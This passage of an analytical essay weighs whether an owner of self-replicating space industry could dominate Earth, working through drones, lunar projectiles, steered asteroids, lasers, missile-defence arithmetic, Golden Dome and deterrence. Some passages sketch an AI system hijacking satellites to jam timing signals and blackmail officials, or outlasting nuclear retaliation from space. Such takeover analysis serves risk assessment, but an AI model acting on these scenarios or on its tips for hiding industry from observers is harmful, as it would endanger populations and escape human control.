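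Lunar soil is also a poor source of explosives, because most explosives contain carbon and nitrogen, which are scarce there. Arming 25 million drones a year with one kilogram of explosive each would take 25,000 tonnes. If a fifth of that is nitrogen, the owner would have to process about 55 million tonnes of ordinary lunar soil a year to extract it, more than the 45 million tonnes that NASA's economical design would need for a million tonnes of machinery. Using polar ice or carbon-rich asteroids would reduce the digging. The drones would also need modern chips, which are the hardest parts to make off the Earth.

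Even a large stock of drones in the right place may not win a war. According to TechRadar, Ukraine's government says its drones struck more than 800,000 verified targets in 2026, a figure that outsiders can't easily check. If it covers about half a year, Ukraine built between three and six drones for every target struck. By the figures in the table, Ukraine also makes several times as many drones as Russia, yet UA.News quotes Firsov as saying that they help to watch the front and hold back Russian assaults, which is far short of making an enemy submit. Russia has many other weapons, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of drones, but it suggests that a large lead in one cheap weapon is not enough to win.

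For a war on Earth, then, off-world drones would matter mainly after industry on the ground had reached its heat limit, and even then they might add little. At that limit, the Earth would have about 10^11 tonnes of machinery. If 1% of it made its own weight in small drones each year, it would produce 100 billion drones a year, more than ten for every person alive. Getting drones past defences and finding targets for them would be harder than making them.

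### Metal and rock from the Moon

A heavy projectile needs no explosive, because it does its damage through speed. Anything that falls to the Earth from the Moon's distance arrives at about 11 km/s, and the energy of each kilogram is

½ × (11,000 m/s)² = 60 million joules

A kilogram of TNT releases about 4.2 million joules, so the projectile carries about 15 times the energy of its own weight in TNT before air resistance slows it. About 1,000 tonnes of projectiles would carry as much energy as the Hiroshima bomb. Launching that mass off the Moon takes only a twentieth of the energy it would have on arrival, because the Earth's gravity speeds it up as it falls. The 1.7 MW that powers NASA's seed factory could in principle supply the launch energy in about 20 days, although no one has designed a mass driver that could throw 1,000 tonnes in one piece.

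Much of a falling object's energy never reaches the ground. Preston and colleagues describe a stony body of about 20 tonnes that exploded 36 km above the El Paso area in 1997. It released the energy of 500 tonnes of TNT but harmed no one below. An iron body of less than 1,000 tonnes that fell in the Sikhote-Alin mountains of eastern Russia in 1947 released about as much energy as the Hiroshima bomb, but it broke up some 5 km above the ground, so the effects on the ground were much smaller. Throwing many small rocks would not solve this problem, since most would burn up or burst at high altitude, so an owner would need large or carefully shaped pieces of metal.

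The projectiles are also hard to aim. An error of 1 cm/s at launch grows to at least 3.5 km over a four-day fall, so a projectile meant for a particular base needs guidance and propulsion to correct its course on the way. The flight takes days, which gives a rival time to track the projectile, move its target, and retaliate, whereas a nuclear missile crosses between continents in about half an hour.

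Nuclear weapons also carry far more energy per tonne than projectiles. A modern warhead weighs a few hundred kilograms and can release as much energy as hundreds of thousands of tonnes of TNT. The lunar industry's entire annual output, a million tonnes of projectiles, would carry the energy of about 15 million tonnes of TNT, less than a third of the largest nuclear test. A state with nuclear weapons gains little from throwing metal at the Earth, but a company or an AI system without them might gain more, because projectiles need no uranium or plutonium.

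RAND found more military use in small projectiles than in large ones. Slender metal weapons that wait in high orbits and fall almost straight down could hit ships, missile silos and tall buildings, but not runways or deep bunkers. With six in orbit for each target, they could strike within two or three hours of an order, and their speed would make them very hard to intercept in the atmosphere. RAND warned that a few dozen could threaten the American fleet, and that countries with modest space programmes, such as India and China at the time, could build them. But a country that needs only a few dozen can launch them on ordinary rockets, without a lunar industry.

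### Turning asteroids towards the Earth

An owner that mines asteroids would probably learn to move them, and a large asteroid carries far more energy than anything a mass driver could throw. Sagan and Ostro (1994), in *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions*, argue that any method of pushing a dangerous asteroid away from the Earth could also push a harmless one towards it. Steering an asteroid into the Earth is harder than deflecting one, but not by orders of magnitude. Their example is the asteroid 1991 OA, which nuclear explosions totalling about 60 megatonnes could put on a collision course in 2070.

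They put the chance that an asteroid large enough to wreck civilisation will hit in the next century at one in a few thousand. They cannot measure the chance that someone would misuse deflection technology, but they think it is probably much higher, given that rulers such as Hitler have controlled modern industrial states. They also argue that waiting to build the technology adds almost no risk, because a survey would probably find a threatening asteroid decades before impact, and engineers could build the means to deflect it then.

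The idea is older than their article. Dandridge Cole and Donald Cox described it in *Islands in Space* (1964), according to *Assessing the Risks of Dual-Use SSSB Deflection*, an essay from the charity Founders Pledge (SSSB stands for small solar system body). The essay gives several reasons to think that asteroids would make poor weapons:

- **Rarity.** Few asteroids pass close enough to be useful, and each can be used only once.
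- **Slowness.** The political situation may have changed completely by the time the asteroid arrives.
- **Visibility.** Rivals with good telescopes could see it coming and push it off course again.
- **Aim.** An attacker has to hit the Earth, or even one country on it, while a defender only has to make the asteroid miss.

The rarity of suitable asteroids is the weakest of these objections. Sagan and Ostro estimated that, of the 100 or so kilometre-sized asteroids then known to cross the Earth's orbit, about one a century would come close enough to steer into the Earth. Astronomers now know of nearly 900 near-Earth asteroids of that size, so the same proportion gives roughly one a decade. Smaller asteroids are far more common. RAND calculated that about 3,600 bodies pass closer than the Moon for every one that hits the Earth, and that an attacker could find a suitable one within a month or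 two.

Slowness is harder to overcome because moving an asteroid quickly takes much more force. To shift its path by a distance d in a time t, an attacker has to change its velocity by about d/t. If the asteroid would otherwise miss by 190,000 km, half the distance to the Moon, an attacker with a month to act must change its velocity by about 73 m/s. NASA's DART probe, which crashed into the asteroid Dimorphos in 2022, changed its speed by less than 3 millimetres per second. Dimorphos is much heavier than the smaller bodies RAND considered, but the gap is still very large. An attacker with ten years needs a change of only about 0.6 m/s, but rivals have all that time to notice.

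The push must also be very precise. RAND estimates that a 1% error in the velocity change could move the point of impact by about 1,000 km, and that hitting within a few kilometres of the target would take an accuracy of about one part in 100,000. Even then, nobody could be sure at what altitude the asteroid would break apart.

RAND concluded that asteroid weapons would probably remain "safely in the realm of science fiction", partly because the equipment to move asteroids would cost at least ten times as much as developing nuclear weapons. The factories' owner would already have much of that equipment, because it could also be used to mine the Moon or build power stations in space. That removes the objection about cost but not the ones about speed and aim. The defender's advantage also depends on being able to launch spacecraft to push the asteroid away, which the owner could prevent if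 it controlled orbit.

The political scientist Daniel Deudney raises a later version of the worry in *Dark Skies* (2020). *Assessing the Risks of Dual-Use SSSB Deflection* quotes him as saying that fears of bombardment are "more plausible after successful colonization than among Earth-bound states". A settlement on Mars, for instance, might come to see the whole Earth as an enemy and would have easier access to asteroids. The essay replies that political divisions on Earth would probably persist, and that settlers might want to conquer parts of the planet and keep its resources intact. It also argues that a civilisation able to move large asteroids would have better weapons than asteroids.

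Deudney's point applies most clearly to an owner with nothing on Earth to lose, such as an AI system whose hardware is all in space. For an owner that wants to rule, a large impact would destroy much of what it hoped to gain. A smaller asteroid could still serve as a threat, but the threat would take months to carry out, and the victim could use that time to fight back.

### Lasers and other beams

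Beams are among the better weapons the essay refers to. They travel at the speed of light, and their owner can fire them repeatedly and adjust their power to the target. Beam weapons range from radio jammers, which many countries already use, to lasers that burn through metal. Preston and colleagues expect lasers in space to work against thin-skinned targets such as aircraft, missiles and fuel tanks, but not armoured vehicles. Clouds block the lasers, and some wavelengths can't get through the lower atmosphere even in clear weather.

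RAND analysed an example with 24 chemical lasers in orbit about 1,250 km up, each with 5 MW of power and a mirror 10 m wide. They could destroy between one and six missiles from a single salvo, depending on where the lasers were when it launched. The attacker could look up the lasers' orbits and launch at the worst moment for the defence. Destroying three missiles would take 500 to 750 kg of laser fuel. These results are only a rough guide because they could change tenfold or more depending on how tough the missiles were.

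A space industry could build larger mirrors and run electric lasers on sunlight, with no fuel to resupply. It could also build many more of them. Distance would still be a problem, because a beam spreads as it travels. The width of the spot it makes is about

2.44 × wavelength × distance ÷ width of the mirror

A 10 m mirror can focus an infrared beam with a wavelength of one micrometre to a spot about 24 cm wide at 1,000 km. From the Moon, the spot is 94 m wide, so the same power is spread over about 150,000 times the area.

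Suppose the owner builds a laser on the Moon with a one-gigawatt beam, 200 times as powerful as one of RAND's. With a 10 m mirror, it would take over 11 minutes to deliver the dose that RAND assumed would destroy a missile. A 100 m mirror would cut that to about seven seconds. If the laser turned a third of its electricity into light, it would need about 11 square kilometres of solar panels and 5 square kilometres of radiators, which a large lunar industry could build.

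Light takes 2.6 seconds to travel to the Moon and back, so by the time a laser beam from the Moon reaches an airliner, the plane has moved about 650 m from where the laser's operators last saw it. They could allow for steady flight, but a pilot who kept turning would be very hard to hit. A laser on the Moon would therefore work best against buildings and satellites, whose positions its owner can predict. To hit aircraft, it would need mirrors in low orbit to aim the beam, and rivals on the ground could shoot at those mirrors.

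Satellites that beam solar power to the Earth may be less dangerous than they seem. An antenna a kilometre wide in a high orbit, sending microwaves with a wavelength of 12 cm, makes a spot about 10 km across on the ground. Five gigawatts spread over that area is less than 60 watts per square metre, compared with about 1,000 in full sunlight. To turn such a satellite into a weapon, the owner would have to build a much larger antenna or use a much shorter wavelength, and inspectors could look for either.

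At a far larger scale, precise aim would matter less. Collectors that captured only a billionth of the Sun's output would gather about twice as much sunlight as the Earth intercepts. Reflecting all of it at the Earth could roughly triple the light falling on the planet, enough to make it uninhabitable. But every rival could see collectors of that size for years before they were complete.

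## Whether numbers would defeat a nuclear-armed rival

An owner would need decades to build solar collectors that could scorch the planet. Until then, it would have to rely on large numbers of smaller weapons. According to claim 5, enough of these weapons would defeat any rival, including a nuclear power. Having more weapons helps a great deal in a conventional war, though it doesn't guarantee victory, but against a nuclear-armed state it helps only if the weapons stop almost every warhead.

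### Numbers in conventional war

In 1914 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out two simple laws of attrition. Suppose two sides start with A0 and B0 units and have A and B left, and that a and b measure how quickly one unit on each side destroys enemy units. If units fight in separate duels, so that the spare ones on the larger side have to wait their turn, the linear law holds:

a(A0 − A) = b(B0 − B)

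If every unit can fire at any enemy unit, the larger side can concentrate its fire, and the square law holds:

a(A0² − A²) = b(B0² − B²)

If 3,000 armed drones fight 1,000 equally good ones until the smaller side has none left, the larger side loses 1,000 under the linear law. Under the square law it loses only about 172, because √(3,000² − 1,000²), or about 2,828, survive. To fight to a draw, the smaller side needs drones three times as effective under the linear law and nine times as effective under the square law.

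An interceptor that rams its target can destroy only one thing, so a fight between interceptors would be closer to the linear law. Lasers can fire repeatedly, which brings them closer to the square law. Real battles follow neither law closely. *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes* (2004), by Thomas Lucas and Turker Turkes, found that neither law fitted the daily records of two of the largest battles of the Second World War well.

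The side that produces more often wins the war. The United States built about 300,000 military aircraft during the Second World War, compared with about 200,000 for Germany and Japan combined. But France fell in six weeks in 1940, even though France and Britain had more tanks than Germany in May and Britain was building aircraft faster. In Vietnam, the American economy was more than a hundred times the size of North Vietnam's, and American aircraft dropped over twice the tonnage of bombs that the Allies had dropped in the Second World War. North Vietnam won, with Soviet and Chinese weapons and a much greater willingness to take losses.

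Stephen Biddle's *Military Power* (2004) finds that no common measure of material strength predicted the winners of twentieth-century wars much better than a coin toss. Ivan Arreguín-Toft's *How the Weak Win Wars* (2001), which covers only lopsided conflicts, finds that the much stronger side won about 71% of those between 1800 and 1998, but only 45% of those after 1950. Many of the later wars were attempts to hold a country against guerrillas, where destroying the enemy's equipment does little to decide the outcome.

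Both sides in Ukraine have huge numbers of drones, and neither has defeated the other. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the London think tank RUSI reported in early 2025 that small drones caused 60 to 70% of Russia's equipment losses, even though 60 to 80% of Ukraine's attack drones failed to reach their targets. Jamming stopped many of them, and both armies responded by using drones that trail a fibre-optic cable. Mass-produced drones have made it very dangerous to move troops in the open, which mostly helps the defender.

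An industry in space might eventually outproduce its rivals by a thousand to one. Armies of similar technology have never fought at such a ratio, but it would probably be enough to destroy a conventional army in the field. A nuclear-armed state losing this way could still threaten to destroy the winner's cities.

### How complete a disarming strike has to be

A second-strike force consists of the nuclear weapons that would survive an attack and could be used in reply. To dominate a state that has one, the owner must destroy the weapons before launch, stop them in flight, or be able to bear the damage. If the rival has N warheads, the owner destroys a share f before launch, and its defences stop a share s of the rest, then

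warheads that arrive = N × (1 − f) × (1 − s)

If both stages stop 95% of the warheads that reach them, two or three out of 1,000 get through. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) says that a single warhead over a major city could kill a million people and flatten 100 square miles. For the defense to have a 90% chance of stopping all 1,000, each warhead must have no more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting past both stages. The owner could not test the system against a real attack, and a shared weakness, such as sensors that are all fooled by the same decoy, could let many warheads through at once.

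An owner with most of its industry off the Earth might bear the damage more easily, because it could keep producing weapons after losing its cities. An AI system with nothing on the ground to lose might bear it most easily.

Silos are easy to find, but a state that sees an attack coming can launch its missiles before the attacker's weapons arrive. Mobile launchers are harder to find. In 1991 American and allied aircraft flew well over a thousand sorties against Iraq's mobile Scud missiles, but the US Air Force's own survey could not confirm that they had destroyed a single launcher. Tens of thousands of radar satellites would help, because they could watch every road in a country continuously, through cloud and at night.

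### Interceptors that are mostly in the wrong place

A missile is easiest to see and hit during its boost phase, the three to five minutes when its engines burn and it has not yet released its warheads and decoys. Interceptors in low orbit can reach it in time only if they happen to be nearby. In the American Physical Society's example, an interceptor leaves its satellite 65 seconds after the launch of a North Korean Hwasong-15, a liquid-fuelled missile that burns for 289 seconds. The interceptor accelerates to 4 km/s and can reach a missile about 1,000 km away.

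A circle of that radius covers less than 1% of the band between 45° north and 45° south, where the interceptors fly. In the study, it therefore takes 400 interceptors to guarantee that at least one is always in range. The solid-fuel Hwasong-18 burns for only about 170 seconds. This roughly halves the distance an interceptor can cover, which cuts the area within its reach to about a quarter and quadruples the number of interceptors needed.

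| Missiles launched together | Interceptors if they fire at once | Interceptors if commanders get 30 seconds to decide |
|---|---|---|
| 1 liquid-fuelled | 400 | 500 |
| 4 liquid-fuelled | 1,600 | 2,200 |
| 10 liquid-fuelled | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| 1 solid-fuelled | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| 10 solid-fuelled | 16,000 | 36,000 |

Each extra missile requires as many additional interceptors as the one before, because the interceptors for all the missiles have to be in range at the same time. If the attacker spaced its launches more than about 200 seconds apart, other interceptors from the same fleet would move into range for the later missiles, so a sensible attacker launches everything together. The figures assume that no interceptor fails and that Alaska and the northern cities of the United States are left undefended.

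The study estimates that the 5,500 interceptors would cost $100 billion to $180 billion and that one more North Korean missile would cost about $20 million. By building that missile, North Korea could force the United States to spend another $10 billion or more. The study does not model Russia's and China's forces, which are larger and more sophisticated.

### Golden Dome

The United States is trying to build such a system. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a shield against missiles from any adversary, now called Golden Dome, and specified that it include interceptors in space. In May 2026 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that a system with those capabilities would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years, with 60% going to the space interceptors. The 7,800 interceptors could engage only ten targets at once, according to The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of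 $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*. They would therefore cost over $70 billion for each target they could engage at once. Even this system could not fully stop an all-out attack, according to The Washington Times (2026).

General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, puts the cost at $185 billion over ten years and says that outside estimates misunderstand his design. The Pentagon has refused to brief the CBO on it, so nobody outside can check whose estimate is more accurate. His aims are also narrower than the president's order. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), the stage due in 2028 will mostly connect existing systems, to guard against a surprise strike on American leaders or an attack by a smaller state. Lasers and other new technology are to follow by 2035.

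The interceptors are still prototypes. The Space Force signed contracts with 12 companies in April 2026 and plans to pay out $3.2 billion in prizes. Guetlein announced in August that 12 contractors had passed the first round of ground tests, and flight tests are due to begin in 2027. According to The Insider's *SpaceX исключили из конкурса на разработку одного из ключевых компонентов системы ПРО*, Bloomberg reported later in the year that the Pentagon had dropped SpaceX and two other companies from the work on control software, and two more from the work on launching interceptors from spacecraft. Guetlein told Congress that the interceptors will not go into production if they prove unaffordable. Defense One (2026) reports that leaving them out would cut the CBO's total to $448 billion, but the system would no longer meet the president's order.

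Funding for Golden Dome is also uncertain. Congress gave its space interceptors $5.6 billion in 2025, but the Senate's majority leader indicated in September 2026 that a further $18 billion for the programme was unlikely to pass that year. Its deputy director, Marcia Holmes, said in November that work was continuing with funds already committed (DefenseScoop, *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues*, 2026). That same month, Waterman reported doubts that the programme would survive a change of president (*Former DoD Official Warns Golden Dome May Not Outlive Trump Presidency*, 2026).

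### If interceptors cost almost nothing

In the studies behind earlier cost estimates, launch made up around 40% of the total. C4ISRNET (2025) reports that analysts now see the interceptors as the main expense because launch prices have fallen. Most of the saving in the scenario would therefore come from automated factories, wherever they are, and less from building on the Moon.

Suppose the owner puts a million tonnes of lunar output a year into interceptors. The American Physical Society assumes that each interceptor weighs 400 kg and the satellite that houses it weighs 200 kg. If propellant, heat shields and carriers take half the output, the owner gets about 830,000 interceptors a year. Thin air drags satellites down from low orbits, and *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026) estimates that about a fifth of a fleet would need replacing every year. At that rate,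 the fleet would level off at around 4.2 million interceptors.

To cover the whole Earth instead of only latitudes up to 45°, the owner needs about 1.4 times as many interceptors per missile, or some 2,300 for each solid-fuelled missile if the interceptors fire immediately. The fleet could then engage about 1,800 missiles launched together, or 900 if it assigned two interceptors to each. Russia has roughly 500 long-range missiles on land and at sea. An owner that meant to shoot down everything its rivals launched would not need time to decide, but Stein and colleagues point out that an ordinary state firing that quickly could destroy a peaceful space launch.

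These numbers depend on light interceptors. *Golden Dome's Space-Based Missile Defense Has a Physics Problem* summarises a 2026 paper in which David Wright, a physicist, estimates that a workable interceptor satellite would weigh 2,490 kg. At that weight, the owner could assign two interceptors each to only about 200 missiles and would have to double output twice more to cover Russia's force. That would take two years if output doubled every year, so the weight matters much less to this owner than to the Pentagon. No country can now afford a shield against today's ballistic missiles, but a large enough industry in space could build one.

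The rival would build more missiles, though. A solid-fuelled missile weighs about 45 tonnes, and on the lighter figure, countering it takes some 2,700 tonnes of lunar output. The owner therefore has to outproduce the rival's missile factories by about 60 to 1 by mass, or nearly six doublings. A rival with automated factories could also make missiles cheaply, and most of them could be empty, since an interceptor has only a minute or two to act and cannot tell which ones carry warheads.

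Faster-burning missiles would be an even better answer. The physicist Richard Garwin argued in 1990 that a missile built to finish burning in 100 seconds would be only 5% heavier. If the defence needs 45 seconds to detect the launch and aim, the interceptor has 55 seconds left to reach the missile. An interceptor that accelerates at ten times the Earth's gravity to 4 km/s covers about 140 km in that time. It starts from about 340 km up, and the missile would probably burn out at around 100 km or lower. The interceptor therefore cannot reach it even from directly overhead, and more interceptors of the same kind would not help. The owner would have to use lasers or keep its interceptors in much lower orbits, where drag would bring them down within days unless they kept burning propellant.

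The owner would get another chance to intercept the warheads during the 20 to 30 minutes they coast through space. With no air to slow them, light balloons follow the same path as heavy warheads, and the American Physical Society considers the problem of telling them apart unsolved. With enough interceptors, the owner could simply shoot at everything. An interceptor traveling at 4 km/s covers 3,600 km in 15 minutes, so about one in 13 of the fleet, or over 300,000 interceptors, would be within reach. To exhaust them, 500 missiles would each have to release more than 600 objects. At a kilogram each, these would use up much of a missile's payload.

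Arena Magazine's opinion piece *Trashing Out* claims that a defender could stop missiles even more cheaply by pushing scrap already in orbit into their path, paying almost nothing per shot. But scrap cannot steer, and it is of little use when it is over the wrong part of the Earth.

A rival might also attack the fleet. A 1990 study at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, cited by Stein and colleagues, found that small ground-launched rockets could destroy undefended interceptors at a fortieth of their cost. Mass production would reverse that advantage if the interceptors became cheap enough. A nuclear explosion in space is more worrying, because it fills Earth's radiation belts, which then slowly damage every satellite that passes through them. An American test in 1962 ruined several satellites over the following months. Four million identical satellites would share the same weaknesses,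 although an industry in space could add shielding and replace lost satellites.

### Ways round a shield

A submarine's missiles are as vulnerable to orbital interceptors as land-based missiles once they have risen above the sea. But the interceptors' owner cannot find the submarine and sink it first, so the shield has to stop every missile the submarine fires. The submarine can also move close to an enemy's coast and fire its missiles on low, short paths, which leaves the defence less time.

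Other weapons never enter space. Nuclear cruise missiles can fly thousands of kilometres at low altitude, where interceptors built to ram missiles in a vacuum are useless and cloud can block a laser. Russia is also developing a nuclear-powered torpedo that would cross an ocean underwater. The American Physical Society lists both among the weapons that could bypass American missile defences, along with short-range missiles fired from ships. The factories' owner could guard its coasts with large numbers of drones.

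A rival could also deliver nuclear warheads without missiles. If it saw a shield being built, it could smuggle warheads into the owner's country years before the shield was ready. Ports in the United States receive over ten million sea containers a year. Robots could perhaps search every container, but that would not stop a bomb that was already in the country. Governments have had good reason to prefer missiles, because a weapon smuggled in peacetime could be found or stolen, but they might accept that risk if they expected their missiles to become useless.

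A shield of millions of satellites would take years to assemble, and rivals might attack it while it was still too small to protect even itself.

### Whether AI will end mutual deterrence

A large industry could supply sensors and interceptors, but its owner would still have to find hidden forces and coordinate strikes against them. AI might matter most for these tasks. In *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2025), Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani consider whether AI could help a state locate submarines and mobile launchers, disable a rival's command systems, or improve missile defence. They conclude that deterrence will probably survive, because an attacker would need to be nearly certain that all of its methods would work together the first time, while the defender could respond with decoys, quieter submarines and better-protected communications. They worry more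 that a government doubting its own deterrent could build more warheads or let its forces launch with less oversight.

Others had already argued that the survival of nuclear forces is less assured. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), argue that accurate weapons and better sensors are weakening the two main protections of these forces, hardened shelters and concealment. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, warns that a state far ahead in AI might neutralise its rivals' nuclear deterrents altogether. Edward Geist of RAND takes the opposite view in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023), where he expects AI to improve deception as well as detection, which could make war more uncertain.

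Winter-Levy and Lalwani's argument from confidence is strong while the two sides are roughly matched, because a leader would have to stake whole cities on a system that nobody had ever used. The argument is weaker against an owner with far more machines, because some hiding places are safe only while no one has enough machines to search them. The oceans cover 360 million square kilometres. If an underwater drone could detect a quiet submarine within 5 km, about 4.6 million drones could watch the whole area. That is fewer than the number of small aerial drones that Ukraine's president says his country makes in a year.

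Underwater drones would cost far more than aerial ones, and their detection range might be much shorter. At a range of 1 km, the search would take 115 million drones. They would also have to report through water that blocks most radio signals, and navies would sink those that came near their patrol areas. Still, the calculation suggests that cost limits a search of the oceans more than physics does. The rival would see the drones spreading for months and would have to decide whether to accept losing its deterrent.

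Claim 5 is most believable when the owner leads in both AI and industry and the rival doesn't adapt. A rival with AI nearly as good can work on concealment and new ways to deliver warheads while the owner builds. The rival's task is also easier, because it needs to get only a few weapons through.

### Destruction, coercion and control

An AI system that hijacked several hundred commercial satellites but had no robots, factories or supporters on the ground could still do serious damage. It could jam or falsify the timing signals that telephone networks and aircraft use, cut off ships and remote regions, and blackmail officials with what its cameras recorded. A study for NIST, the American standards agency, estimated that losing GPS would cost the United States about $1 billion a day. But good atomic clocks can keep time without GPS for months, and less than 5% of the world's communications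 go by satellite. Governments could track the hijacked satellites and shoot them down or cut off their ground stations, and the AI system could not replace them. Its position would get steadily worse as services on the ground recovered, so it could not take over the world with satellites alone.

An owner with thousands of times more assets in orbit, and factories to replace them, would be much less vulnerable there. If it builds 830,000 interceptors a year, it can lose thousands and keep operating. Those numbers would do much less to weaken a rival's systems on the ground. Once every rival satellite is destroyed, more interceptors would not damage an optical cable on the sea floor. To do more damage, the owner would need weapons that can strike the surface, and to govern the territory it would need a lasting presence there.

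Large numbers of machines most directly provide destructive power, but nuclear-armed states can already destroy each other. Large numbers could also let the factories' owner destroy selectively. The owner could shoot down a rival's satellites and keep it out of space without killing anyone. The rival would have to decide whether that was worth a nuclear war, and it very likely would not be. Nuclear weapons protect a state's survival much better than they protect its satellites, so the owner could take control of orbit in small steps even if its missile defenses would let many warheads through.

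Coercion on the ground is harder because the victim has to believe that giving in will make it safer. *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (Sechser and Fuhrmann, 2013) found that when nuclear-armed states threatened force to make another state change course, they succeeded about 20% of the time, compared with about 32% for states without nuclear weapons. The states and their demands differed, so the comparison does not prove that the weapons were useless, but overwhelming destructive power was clearly not enough to make most threats succeed. An owner of factories in space could probably extract major concessions from countries with no nuclear weapons and no protector. A nuclear-armed government would be more likely to refuse a demand to disarm and submit, because it keeps its weapons to prevent that outcome.

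Lasting control takes forces among the population. James Quinlivan's *Force Requirements in Stability Operations* (1995) puts the need in the hardest cases at about 20 soldiers or police for every 1,000 inhabitants, or 164 million for a world of 8.2 billion people. No state could recruit that many, but robots might do the job. At 100 kg each, they would weigh about 16 million tonnes if built on Earth. If they came from the Moon, carriers and heat shields would bring the total to about 66 million tonnes, at the same ratio as for the smaller drones. Factories on Earth could supply the robots much sooner, and the owner would still have to deal with the rival's nuclear weapons before the robots could land.

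## Stopping it by force

The owner would have to let its industry grow for years before it could land robot police anywhere or fill low orbits with interceptors. According to claim 6, rivals could not stop this growth. What a rival could achieve by force depends on when it attacks: before launch, while the seed factory still needs imports, after the factory can do without them, or after the owner has armed it.

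### From the launch pad to an armed industry

Before launch, all of a rival's targets are on Earth. The rival could hack the AI project that designs the machines, press suppliers to withhold chips, or damage the launch site, which is hard to hide and easy to hit. But these targets are probably in the owner's territory, and bombing them would start a war. The rival would be fighting that war over a 100-tonne cargo that looks much like equipment for a peaceful Moon base.

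After the seed lands, its owner still has to send it the parts it cannot make, and those shipments pass through low orbits, where existing weapons can reach them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* explains that missile-defence interceptors can double as anti-satellite weapons. Satellites are often easier to hit than missiles because they follow predictable paths and rarely have decoys. A missile can typically climb to about half its maximum range, so one with a range of 2,000 km could hit a satellite 1,000 km up. Nearly all of today's interceptors fall far short of the high orbits at 36,000 km, and the Moon is ten times farther away.

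No state has used such a missile against another state's satellite. Doing so would be a clear use of force, and the debris would endanger the attacker's own satellites. The Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2026) counts 6,904 catalogued pieces of debris from past tests, 2,773 of them still in orbit. In wars, states have so far used only non-destructive methods against satellites, such as jamming. Jamming would suit an attack on a young factory, because people on Earth may still be steering its robots by radio. Cutting the link would halt the factory's growth without killing anyone, but the robots could start again once the link returned.

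A rival could also attack the factory itself. Crashing a spacecraft into the Moon from low Earth orbit takes a delta-v of only about 3.1 km/s, instead of the 6 needed to land, because the spacecraft doesn't have to brake. A rocket that lifts 100 tonnes to low orbit could send about 50 tonnes into the Moon. The impact, at around 2.5 km/s, would release about three-quarters as much energy as the same weight of TNT. A well-aimed hit would probably wreck a factory like NASA's 1980 design. If nobody lived there, the attack would be less provocative than bombing a launch site, but the owner might still respond with force.

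Once the factory makes all its own parts, the attacker has to destroy machines faster than they multiply. If it destroys a share f of them and the survivors can still copy themselves, it sets the owner back by

log2(1/(1 − f)) doublings

Destroying 90% of the machines sets the owner back 3.3 doublings, which is more than three years if their number doubles every year but only about 100 days if it doubles every month. Destroying 99% sets the owner back twice as long. An attack does more lasting damage if it hits something the industry has only one of, such as the chip laboratory that would serve the whole Moon in Metzger's plan. Otherwise the rival has to keep attacking, and the owner will probably spread its machines out after the first attack.

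Once the owner has armed, its interceptors can shoot at anything the rival launches. The rival could launch many spacecraft at once or attack the owner's satellites in low orbits, but both become harder with every year that the owner's factories grow. The rival could also strike the owner's territory on Earth, if the owner has any, but it would risk nuclear retaliation.

### How much the target grows before an attack arrives

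The time a rival needs matters less than the number of doublings that fit into it:

doublings gained = (time to notice + time to decide + time to arrive) ÷ doubling time

The table uses illustrative delays. Every row allows six months for the decision, about as long as Israel took to bomb a reactor in Syria in 2007 after obtaining photographs from inside it. The rival notices a factory after one month if it is on the Moon, six months if it is at a near-Earth asteroid and a year if it is in the main belt. Building a weapon takes two years if the rival does not already have one. The asteroid figures include waiting for a good departure date, which for Ceres comes about every 15 months.

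| Target | Total delay | Growth if stock doubles every year | Growth if it doubles every three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon, weapon ready | 7 months | 1.5 times | 5 times |
| Moon, weapon not yet built | 31 months | 6 times | 1,300 times |
| Near-Earth asteroid, weapon ready | 30 months | 6 times | 1,000 times |
| Main belt, weapon ready | 41 months | 11 times | 13,000 times |

If its mass doubled every year, a 100-tonne seed factory would grow to only about 1,100 tonnes before even the slowest attack arrived. It would still be a small industry with few weapons, so a rival would have time to destroy it. If its mass doubled every three months, the factory in the asteroid belt would reach 1.3 million tonnes before the first attack arrived.

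A spacecraft can reach the Moon in only a few days, so nearly all of the delay in attacking there comes from noticing, deciding and building the weapon. A rival could shorten that delay by keeping a few suitable spacecraft ready, at a small cost compared with its other forces. For the main belt, travel and the wait for a departure date alone take almost two years. Using more propellant shortens the trip, but an owner that wants to escape attack still has good reason to move its machines to the belt early, even though the Moon is a better place to start.

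### What rivals could see

Rivals would almost certainly see the launches. Early-warning satellites detect the heat of rocket engines anywhere on Earth, and radars and telescopes track what reaches orbit. A factory on the Moon would also be hard to hide. NASA's Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter has photographed parts of the Moon at half a metre per pixel, and at that resolution a factory 120 m wide would be 240 pixels across.

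Deeper in space, a factory's waste heat would reveal it. *Technosignatures in the Thermal Infrared* (2019), a paper about searching for alien industry, explains why better technology does not remove the problem. Computers now use far less energy per calculation than in the 1960s, but they still turn all of it into heat, and together they use much more power.

Stone nevertheless thinks someone might hide the early stages of a Dyson swarm by posing as an asteroid mining company, turning thin collectors edge-on to Earth, or working on the far side of the Sun. He puts the chance that this would work at only about 20%, and doubts the secret would last long.

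NASA's next asteroid-hunting telescope gives a way to test that estimate. The agency was still assembling and testing it in May 2026 and plans to launch it no earlier than September 2027 (NASA, *Near-Earth Object Surveyor*, 2026). *The Near-Earth Object Surveyor Mission* (Mainzer, Masiero and colleagues, 2023) describes an infrared telescope with a 50 cm aperture that will look for warm objects from a point about 1.5 million km closer to the Sun than the Earth is. A source as far away as the Sun that gives off a gigawatt of heat at 27 °C would be 17 to 43 times brighter than the telescope needs. It could therefore detect a source at the same distance and temperature that gives off as little as about 23 to 59 MW.

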